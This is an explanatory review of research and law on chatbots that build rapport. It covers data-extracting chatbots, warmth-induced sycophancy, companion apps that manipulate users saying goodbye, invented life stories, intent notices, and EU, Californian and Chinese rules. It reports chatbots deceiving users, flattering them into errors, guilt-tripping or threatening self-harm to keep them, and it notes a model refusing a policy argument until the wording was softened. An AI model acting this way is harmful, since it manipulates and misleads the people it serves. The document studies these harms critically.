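Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested how much a chatbot built to extract personal information can find out. They told the 502 participants only that the study was about the experience of using a chatbot. Afterwards they explained the real purpose and let people withdraw their data.

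Each person talked to one of four kinds of chatbot. The first was an ordinary chatbot, the second asked openly for personal details, and the third dealt with the user's request before asking for details. The fourth, the reciprocal version, worked like the third but also showed empathy, promised confidentiality and told short stories about other people's experiences.

| Chatbot | Personal information collected | Users caught giving false details |
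|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Least | 3 |
| Reciprocal | More than the ordinary one | 4 |
| Helpful first | Most (level with direct) | 17 |
| Direct | Most (level with helpful first) | 16 |

The last column comes from a sample of people who admitted giving false details, which the researchers checked mainly against the recruitment platform's records.

Zhan and colleagues consider reciprocity clearly the best strategy, although the reciprocal chatbot collected significantly less personal data than the direct and helpful-first ones. They favor it because people rarely lied to the reciprocal chatbot and trusted it about as much as they trusted the ordinary one. Participants expressed discomfort in 34% of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19% of those with the helpful-first one, but none reported any with the reciprocal one.

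The fairest test of reciprocity compares the reciprocal chatbot with the helpful-first one, because the reciprocal chatbot followed the same steps and added the social ones. The additions made people reveal less but also made them less wary. The stories may have contributed little to this. The few participants who disliked the reciprocal approach objected mainly to the stories, which they found "inauthentic", and nobody complained about the supportive tone.

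Those stories were also about other people, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot can extract data by talking about its own life. Other experiments make this plausible. In Lee's four-week study, users disclosed more deeply to a chatbot that talked about itself, and Kleinert and colleagues found a small effect of the same kind.

Asking for personal information seems to matter more than being friendly. Over 90% of the people who talked to one of the three data-collecting chatbots revealed something personal, compared with 24% of those who got a voluntary form before their chat. Most of what they revealed was fairly harmless, such as their age, hobbies and country, and they mentioned health conditions and income less often.

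Users may also misjudge what they are risking. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots for mental health support. Participants took human-like empathy as a sign of human-like accountability, and wrongly believed that the health privacy law binding licensed therapists also covered their chats. They valued emotional disclosures less than financial or location data. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, one participant felt safer telling secrets to the AI than to a person, although the AI's operator may keep a copy of them.

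Researchers have shown that a chatbot can be designed to collect personal data, and that people are less suspicious of it when its manner is supportive. These studies don't show a company or criminal misusing the data, so that remains a fear. Zhan and colleagues ran the chatbots on their university's computers and don't report that anyone was harmed.

### Sound advice

Friendly people sometimes soften or avoid hard truths, and chatbots learn from their writing. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026) tested whether training a model to be warm makes it less accurate.

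The researchers had GPT-4o make about 3,700 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself and two sizes of Meta's Llama, on the warmer replies. The original and retrained models answered the same questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Warm models made more mistakes on all four subjects. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, so a model that had got 20 of every 100 questions wrong would now get about 27 wrong. (The abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, but the largest average increase on any of the four tests was 8.6. The higher figures may describe particular models and conditions.)

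The researchers also added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the questions:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

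In one example, a user who was feeling down suggested that the Earth was flat. The original model corrected the mistake, while the warm one sympathised and agreed. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the same title (2026) gives a medical example. Most models recognise the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack as a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

When users told the model they felt close to it, the accuracy gap did not widen significantly. In these tests, expressing sadness reduced accuracy more than expressing closeness did. This is a risk for anyone who turns to a friendly chatbot for comfort and asks it a medical question in the same conversation.

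Warmth itself is the likely cause. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. All but the smallest of the warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable. The warm models gave shorter replies, but this explained little of the difference. Using a system prompt to ask a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect, which suggests that an operator who only writes a friendly persona takes less risk than one who retrains the model.

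Ibrahim and colleagues tested warm language and measured the models' answers, but they did not test self-disclosure or measure users' decisions. They acknowledge that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training that avoids the problem. All five models date from 2024, and current ones may be better at combining warmth with accuracy.

Chatbots that agree too readily seem to harm their users. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports on experiments, published in *Science*, in which people asked chatbots for advice about personal conflicts. Those who got flattering advice became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also preferred the flattering models, even when the advice was bad, so a company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings may make the problem worse.

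Nobody has yet tested these steps together by measuring whether people make worse decisions because a chatbot was trained to be warm. The harm is therefore an inference, and one earlier result counts against it. In the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, a warm manner made an assistant less persuasive, so users may give a friendly chatbot's mistakes less weight.

### Goodbyes and professed needs

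When a companion chatbot answers a goodbye with "I need you", it is making an emotional disclosure. The disclosure is invented, like a chatbot's claim to have watched a film, but it puts more pressure on the user because the natural response to someone who is lonely is to stay, not just to reply. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so the operator can profit when the user stays.

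*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular companion apps respond to goodbyes. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user, chat briefly with a companion and then say it was leaving, 200 times per app. Two of them checked each reply for emotional manipulation, such as guilt or pressure to answer.

De Freitas and colleagues found manipulation in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies to farewells, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 27% of Character.ai's and 14% of Chai's. They found none in replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. In their abstract, they describe manipulation in 37% of "1,200 real farewells", but a language model wrote the users' messages, and the figure drops to 31% when Flourish is included. In about a fifth of the manipulative replies, or 8% of all replies from the other five apps,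 the chatbot implied that leaving would hurt it.

They then tested five such replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 adults only read a goodbye and the reply to it, then rated how likely they were to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
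|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |

All five replies kept people longer than an ordinary goodbye did. The reply in which the chatbot claimed a need was the least effective, adding only 26 seconds, and it made people much more inclined to quit. The most effective reply made people curious and revealed nothing about the chatbot. In a third experiment, that reply worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on rapport.

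People stayed longer partly out of politeness. In a sample of conversations where people had answered the manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they were leaving. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Some comforted the chatbot first, such as one who told it, "You have been more than enough".

These people had only just met Jessie. A plea from a companion that someone has talked to every night for a year could be much harder to ignore, and De Freitas and colleagues did not test that.

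### What long-term users describe

Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, all of whom had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion as young adults. Some used companion apps, while others used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats.

Several companions claimed to have needs of their own. One repeatedly asked a woman every morning whether she truly loved it. When another user complained that he was tired of studying, his companion said it worried that he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He stopped discussing his studies and asked what was troubling it.

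The worst case involved a woman who tried to leave a jealous and insulting companion, which answered, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself". She said the threat scared her even though she knew the companion wasn't a real person. Another user of the app had based the companion on a book character with a mental illness, so the threat may have come from that role rather than from anything the company planned.

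Two other cases involve money. One participant's companion claimed that he was autistic too and that his family had hated this about him. The participant felt understood and thought the $40 he paid was well spent. Another participant's companion blocked her whenever they argued. She used up her free messages winning him back and then had to pay for more. This is the study's closest example of professed emotion being turned directly into revenue.

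Invented experiences could also be comforting. One woman who felt lonely on a trip sent her chatbot companion a photo, and he recommended a nearby restaurant. She found it and asked how he knew about it, and he said he had eaten there on a business trip. She knew he had made the story up, but it still made her feel less alone.

Chen and Hiniker use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's urge to build and look after relationships and that serve the product at the user's expense. Their examples show what companion chatbots wrote and how users interpreted it, but not why the companies' systems produced it. A model may write needy lines because it was trained on romantic fiction. But Flourish's record suggests that needy goodbyes can be avoided.

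The study shows that such pressure occurs outside the laboratory and that some people give in to it. It can't show how common any of this is, because it had only 16 participants and some of them had already posted about their relationships online.

### Four weeks with a friendlier model

The strongest evidence on independence comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 UK adults talk to a version of Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. The relationship-seeking versions disclosed more and more about themselves, claimed lived experience, joked and expressed emotions, while the relationship-avoiding versions were cold and formal.

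| Rating, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

"Reliance" combines wanting to discuss problems with the model, using information it gave and acting on its advice, so the trial is one of the few long tests of whether a disclosing chatbot changes what people do. People relied slightly more on the friendlier model, although they found it no more helpful. The effect was only just significant (p = 0.042) and was self-reported. Self-disclosure was also just one part of the model's friendlier manner.

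The appeal of the friendlier versions faded, and their lead on engagement fell from 11 points to 4. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations increased in every group, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. But most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may reflect ordinary sadness about that loss rather than dependence.

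To look for individual cases, the researchers counted people whose sadness at parting grew while their enjoyment fell. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Together with the published odds ratio, this implies a rate of about 25% with relationship-seeking models and about 21% with relationship-avoiding ones. The test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.05, so this result needs replication.

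As a behavioural measure, the trial also let participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. On average, the relationship-seeking versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

People became most attached to moderately relationship-seeking chatbots, while the most extreme versions put them off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already close to the moderate level.

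After four weeks, the friendlier manner had made no measurable difference to emotional health or to loneliness and social connection. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way, so a sizeable average benefit or harm is unlikely. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the result can't be used to judge whether using one is better or worse than using none. A few people could also have been seriously harmed with little effect on the average. If one user in a hundred got worse by one standard deviation, the average would change by only 0.01 standard deviations.

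### Whether users are attached or addicted

Feeling sad after a chat does not mean a person is addicted. Critics such as Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues (2025) question the idea of chatbot addiction because there is too little evidence that people suffer negative consequences or struggle to function.

Researchers don't agree on what to measure when they study dependence on AI. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, many questionnaires are adapted from ones about social media or smartphones, and some may not distinguish emotional dependence from practical reliance. Someone who writes every work email with a chatbot could get a high score without feeling anything for it. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another scoping review, describes research that treats a feeling of "incompleteness" without access to AI as a sign of emotional attachment,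 though people might say the same about their phone or car.

An editorial, *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, proposes the term "AI attachment dysregulation" for a person's inability to adapt when a particular AI relationship changes or ends. It presents this as a hypothesis, not an established syndrome, and adds that a meaningful bond can support a person's life.

Many users do report benefits. De Freitas and colleagues, who documented the manipulative goodbyes, had earlier found that AI companions relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard. The review *Human 2.0?* describes a study in which Replika users said their AI friend made them less lonely and was always available, but could become addictive.

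It is unclear whether this relief lasts. The scoping review on mental health harms cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that linked chatbot use and loneliness in both directions. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, and heavy use may leave them lonelier. Chen and Hiniker also cite a randomised experiment in which AI companions drew time and energy away from human relationships, though only for some groups.

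Experiments have shown that a chatbot can keep someone in a conversation for about a minute longer, and that people feel somewhat sadder to stop using a friendlier one. Addiction remains unproven, and a lasting loss of human relationships is at most a plausible inference.

### Who seems most exposed

People who talk to chatbots about their feelings seem to be at greater risk than other users. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants who discussed personal matters relied on the model 8.6 points more than those who discussed politics, over three times the effect of the friendlier manner. When people discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking model, the estimate rose to one additional case of growing sadness and fading enjoyment for every 11 people. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes another trial, lasting several weeks, that found signs of more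 reliance and loneliness among heavy or emotionally expressive users, while others got some relief or companionship.

Lonely people may be especially vulnerable. *Human 2.0?* describes a survey in which people who relied too much on AI friends also tended to be lonelier and more afraid of being judged. A survey can't show whether the loneliness and fear came before or after the overreliance.

Chatbots may endanger people prone to psychosis, but *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* describes the direct evidence as limited, consisting mainly of case reports and conceptual papers. A case report can show that someone became ill during intensive chatbot use, but not that the chatbot caused the illness. Better data are hard to get because conversations are private. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, reports that a team at Carnegie Mellon University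 is studying court documents and simulated conversations instead. The team is concerned that attachment could make people more open to harmful suggestions.

In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers' use of companion chatbots. Users wrote about finding comfort, exploring their identity and rehearsing relationships, but also about emotional dependence and trouble at school. They felt guilt, obligation or grief even when they knew the companion was artificial. People with strong feelings about their companions are more likely to post, so these accounts don't show how common such problems are.

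Evidence on younger children is even thinner. The smart-speaker study by Lee, Park and colleagues suggests that invented experiences can encourage children as well as adults to open up. But the experiments on data collection, goodbyes and relationship-seeking models recruited only adults. Nobody has run a comparable trial to test whether children find it harder to leave a chatbot that says it will be lonely.

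## Labels, warnings, design limits and law

Rapport-based influence develops in steps, and a safeguard can only help at the step it targets. A notice that the user is talking to an AI can change how close the user feels to it. A notice that the chatbot is trying to persuade or sell can change how much weight the user gives its recommendation. A ban on invented life stories prevents that kind of self-disclosure, and a rule on how chatbots respond to goodbyes protects people who are already attached and want to leave. Lawmakers have mostly relied on AI labels, which seem to do little to reduce persuasion when people already know they are talking to a machine.

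### The intent-notice experiment

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) has the best comparison of an AI label with an intent notice. They recruited 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU began requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI.

Participants rated a policy on a 0 to 100 scale, discussed it with a chatbot for two to six rounds, and rated it again. The researchers took 60 policies from the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, mostly ones where chatbots had been especially persuasive. They also reused the most effective instruction from those experiments, which told the chatbot to rely on facts and evidence and not to reveal its goal. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, and all participants read that it was contacting them on behalf of a campaign that supported the policy.

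The three randomly assigned groups differed only in what the survey page showed them. The chatbot's server never received participants' group assignments, so the chatbot could not tailor its replies to a person's group.

| Group | What people saw | People | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | A plain chat window | 509 | 12.6 points |
| AI label | The EU's "AI generated" badge, a statement that the partner was a chatbot and not a person, and a banner during the chat | 494 | 13.1 points |
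| AI label and intent notice | The same badge and statement, plus the position the chatbot would argue for, its instructions, and a banner about its aim | 497 | 6.3 points |

The AI label made practically no difference. After adjustment, the gap between the first two groups was 0.06 points (90% confidence interval −1.97 to 2.08). Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had decided in advance to treat effects below 3.7 points as negligible, and their test ruled out larger ones. The label also had no meaningful effect on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

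Of the people who saw the label, 98% remembered it, but it gave them no new information. In every group, at least 98% knew that they had talked to a chatbot, and 30% of the people who saw no label falsely remembered one. An AI label did reduce closeness in the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, probably because the people without the label believed that their partner was human. A label is useful when it corrects a mistake, as it would have on the Reddit forum where AI accounts posed as people.

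The intent notice roughly halved the shift compared with the label alone, reducing it by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who read the notice rated the conversation as more manipulative, by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, and said they had argued against the chatbot more in their heads, by 0.5 points. They also felt 5 points colder towards it on a scale from 0 to 100, but not significantly angrier. They didn't cut the conversation short, and wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice (3.4 against 3.0). The notice therefore seems to have worked by making people listen more critically. But the researchers asked about critical listening only after the second attitude rating, so they can't show that it caused the smaller shift.

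The estimated effect of the notice was negative for all 60 policies, but this consistency is weaker evidence than it seems because only about 25 people discussed each policy and the statistical model pulls each policy's estimate towards the overall average. Comparing the more and less persuadable halves of the list is more informative. Relative to no notice, the intent notice reduced the shift by 7.6 points in one half and 6.2 in the other.

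### Sales and long relationships

The notice contained several pieces of information, and the experiment can't separate their effects. One was that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim, which looks bad whatever the aim is. A shop's chatbot that sells openly has no such instructions, so a notice about it might have less effect. However, everyone in the experiment knew from the start that a campaign was behind the chatbot. Someone who thinks a film chatbot is a neutral adviser would learn more from a notice that it earns a commission than the participants did from theirs.

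The closest evidence on sales, the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, is less encouraging. A warning and a "Sponsored" label had only a small and uncertain effect on what people chose. If the label had halved the effect of persuasion, as the intent notice did, the share choosing a sponsored book would have dropped by about 17 points, which is just outside the confidence interval. The label may have had less effect because it marked products as sponsored but did not quote the chatbot's instructions.

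Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested a chatbot that persuaded with facts rather than rapport, and their participants stated an attitude after one conversation of a few rounds. The researchers acknowledge that someone who sees the same banner every evening for a year may stop reading it. A user who is fond of a companion may also forgive it for trying to persuade them. A notice on the first day could work better than one after a month, because it could stop the attachment from forming. To find out, researchers would have to show the notice to new and established users of a companion chatbot and then have the chatbot recommend something.

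A smaller shift doesn't always benefit the user. The notice would presumably also make a health service's chatbot less persuasive when its advice was accurate, and the experiment didn't measure whether people became better at telling true claims from false ones.

Intent notices would also hurt honest operators. People who read the notice considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, by about a third of a point each on seven-point scales. The AI label had neither effect. Few companies will volunteer to disclose their intent while their competitors stay silent, and those that do can describe their aims misleadingly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that intent notices should be binding and open to audit. They suggest as a model the EU's rules on political advertising, which don't cover chatbots but require advertisers to name the sponsor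 and explain how they targeted the recipient.

Even an honest notice of the operator's intent would leave out many of the life stories a chatbot invents. An operator can publish its instructions to the chatbot, but a language model may claim a childhood or a favourite cinema without being told to. Preventing such claims requires limits on what the chatbot can say.

### Limits on what a chatbot may claim

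The most direct limit is to ban chatbots from inventing personal histories. This is also easy to implement, since a single instruction removed nearly all such claims in Chen's tests. A chatbot could still express sympathy by saying "that sounds exhausting" without claiming to have had a hard week itself. The ban would need an exception for users who ask for fiction, such as someone who wants the chatbot to play a pirate.

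This limit acts on the first link, so it would remove whatever influence the invented past has. That influence may be small, and a chatbot could still use warmth, flattery and a long list of facts.

The chatbot should also say plainly what it is whenever this matters, not only in a label above the chat. A user who reads "you are talking to an AI" and then "I cried at the ending" gets conflicting messages. If asked whether it liked the film, the chatbot could answer that it is an AI and hasn't watched it, but that reviewers praised the ending. The experiment by Gilani and colleagues suggests that a chatbot can be this open without losing much rapport. But plain statements mainly protect users from false beliefs and may not make them harder to persuade, since Tomaino found that people argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI.

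Operators could also separate friendly talk from paid recommendations. For example, a companion app could show sponsored products in a separate panel with neutral descriptions, and keep the chatbot from praising them or using what the user has confided to choose them. This is meant to keep the user's closeness to the chatbot from affecting their judgement of a product. The separation would have to cover unsponsored products too, because a chatbot can also steer people by warning them about the alternatives, as in the book experiment. No published experiment seems to have tested such a separation, and some companies would resist it because advertisers would pay for recommendations within the conversation.

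The last limit is a ban on chatbots professing need, for example by saying "I need you", expressing jealousy, or threatening self-harm if the user leaves. Companies would lose very little, because such pleas barely delayed people in the goodbye experiments by De Freitas and colleagues and made them more inclined to quit. The ban would still allow "I want to say one more thing", the reply that kept people in the conversation longest. A rule that the chatbot must let people leave when they say goodbye would cover both.

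### Counting human-like claims

Limits like these need a test, because an operator can't read every conversation. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built one called AnthroBench. It counts 14 human-like behaviours in four categories:

| Category | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Claims to be a person | Sentience, personal history, personal relationships, first-person pronouns |
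| Claims to have a body | A physical form, movement, sensory experience |
| Inner states | Desires, emotions, agency |
| Relationship-building | Empathy, validation, relatability, naming a friendship or romance with the user |

A language model plays the user in a five-turn conversation, which it opens with one of 960 messages. Some of these ask the chatbot about itself. In one, a user who feels burnt out asks what the chatbot enjoyed doing as a child. Three other language models then check each of the chatbot's messages for each behaviour, except pronouns, which a program counts. A behaviour counts as present if at least two of the three models find it.

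Ibrahim and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, all from 2024. The four had similar profiles. Relationship-building was the most common category, and validation and first-person pronouns were the only behaviours that appeared in more than half of every model's messages. The researchers suspect that developers train their models to be friendlier and to mention a family or childhood less often. The models still made some personal claims. One advised an anxious user, "For me, I've found it helpful to take some deep breaths".

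For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first turn, so a test with only one question would miss many of them. But a rare behaviour that was equally likely in each of five turns would also first appear after the first turn about four fifths of the time, so this doesn't show that the behaviours become more likely as a conversation goes on. The researchers also found that a human-like message was more likely in the turn right after another one. That could mean that one such message leads to another, but some conversations may invite them throughout.

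The researchers then checked whether these counts match people's impressions. They had 1,101 adults talk for 10 to 20 minutes to a version of Gemini instructed to show either many of the behaviours or few. People rated the version with many behaviours 4.0 out of 5 for human-likeness and the other 3.25. The counts therefore predict how human a chatbot seems, but the researchers didn't test whether they predict its influence, because nobody received a recommendation to accept or reject. All the behaviours also varied together, so it is unclear which of them raised the ratings.

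The separate counts are more useful to a regulator or an operator than a total, because a chatbot that meets the limits described above could score zero on personal history and high on empathy. Testers can also write their own scenarios. For example, they could tell the chatbot that it earns a commission on one product and count how often it claims an experience or a feeling just before recommending that product. Five turns are too few to test a companion that people use for months, but the published tool can run longer conversations.

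### Developers' own rules

Companies that make language models also write general rules for them. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets a strict standard of honesty. Claude may play a character with another name for an operator, but it must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses, and it should support emotional reliance only if the person would approve of it on reflection. Role-play that a user sets up doesn't count as lying. A life story that an operator invents for Claude's character is a harder case, because the user didn't ask for it and may not recognise it as fiction.

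In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Pretending to be lonely so that someone keeps paying would be hard to reconcile with several of these. But values this broad leave a lot to the model's judgement, so how a model handles a line like "I loved that film" has to be tested rather than inferred from the document.

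Small changes in wording can also affect what a model refuses to do. While preparing their experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that GPT-5.6-terra refused to argue for one of the 60 policies, a flat tax, in 5 of 10 attempts. The policy mentioned higher taxes for people on lower incomes. After the researchers softened this to say that some of them "may pay more tax", the model argued for it every time. It also argued for the other policies when instructed to hide its aim. This was in July, before OpenAI revised the Model Spec, so newer models may behave differently.

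### The law in December 2026

A companion chatbot could clearly tell every user that it is an AI and still invent a feeling to sell a product. For example, it could say that a film made it cry and that it would love to share the film with the user, while its operator earns a commission on the rental.

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design chatbots so that people are clearly informed, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the transparency rules are meant to reduce risks including deception and manipulation. McCann FitzGerald's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations* reports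 that an earlier draft suggested periodic reminders where users may form emotional attachments. But the duty only covers disclosing that the chatbot is an AI, so the film chatbot complies with it regardless of what feelings it claims to have.

Article 5 goes further by banning certain uses of AI outright, and has applied since 2 February 2025, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*, a guide from a Luxembourg business federation. One ban covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that aim to distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. An unwanted film rental would hardly count as significant harm, but losing one's savings to a companion chatbot might.

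A second ban covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it too applies only where there is significant harm. A court would have to decide whether loneliness counts as a social situation.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left both bans and the duty to inform users unchanged, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. The amendment adds bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It also makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for enforcement when the same company develops both the model and the chatbot, as with most of the best-known assistants.

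California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. As enacted, it applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but not to those used only for customer service. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human. They must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind that user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People injured by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

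None of these duties limits what feelings a companion chatbot may claim to have or what it may sell, as long as it discloses that it is an AI. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), which compares Chinese and American rules, describes this as the general approach in California and New York, where the laws let adults decide what kind of relationship they want with an AI and intervene mainly in extreme cases such as self-harm.

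**China.** Rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's character and way of communicating and provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are outside their scope unless they do this too. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text, shows that the rules reach several links in the chain:

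- **Disclosure by the user:** The service must not generate content that coaxes out private information.
- **Dependence:** It must not please users so excessively that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Operators may not make dependence, psychological control or the replacement of human contact a goal of the service.
- **Decisions:** It must not use psychological manipulation or similar methods to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests.
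- **Leaving:** When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them.

Operators must also tell users that they are talking to an AI and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors.

The ban on manipulation comes closest to covering the film chatbot. It doesn't require significant harm, and an AI label is no defence. It is unclear whether renting a film on false grounds is an "unreasonable" decision, whether it harms the user's interests, and how much small talk turns a shopping assistant into an emotional service. 董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the rules still need clearer definitions of their main concepts.

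The table shows whether each rule would forbid the invented feeling, assuming the chatbot always discloses that it is an AI. The answers depend on the product and the service.

| Rule | Companion sells a cheap film | Companion persuades a lonely user to spend their savings | Shopping assistant sells a cheap film |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Almost certainly not | Possibly | Almost certainly not |
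| California's SB 243 | No | No | No |
| China's rules | Unclear | Probably | No, unless it offers continuing emotional interaction |

China's rules have the widest reach, but their fines are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports fines of roughly $1,500 to $15,000 for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and up to about $30,000 for harm to people's life or health. These fines apply where no other law sets a penalty. The authorities can also order a company to stop the service, which would be a greater threat to a large company.

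General consumer law may cover cases that the AI laws miss. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers misleading claims that are likely to make an average consumer buy something they otherwise wouldn't, and it doesn't require significant harm. Whether a chatbot misleads buyers by saying a product "made me cry" depends on whether they take it literally, which researchers could test. A hidden commission is easier to challenge, because the directive also covers sellers who conceal that they are selling.
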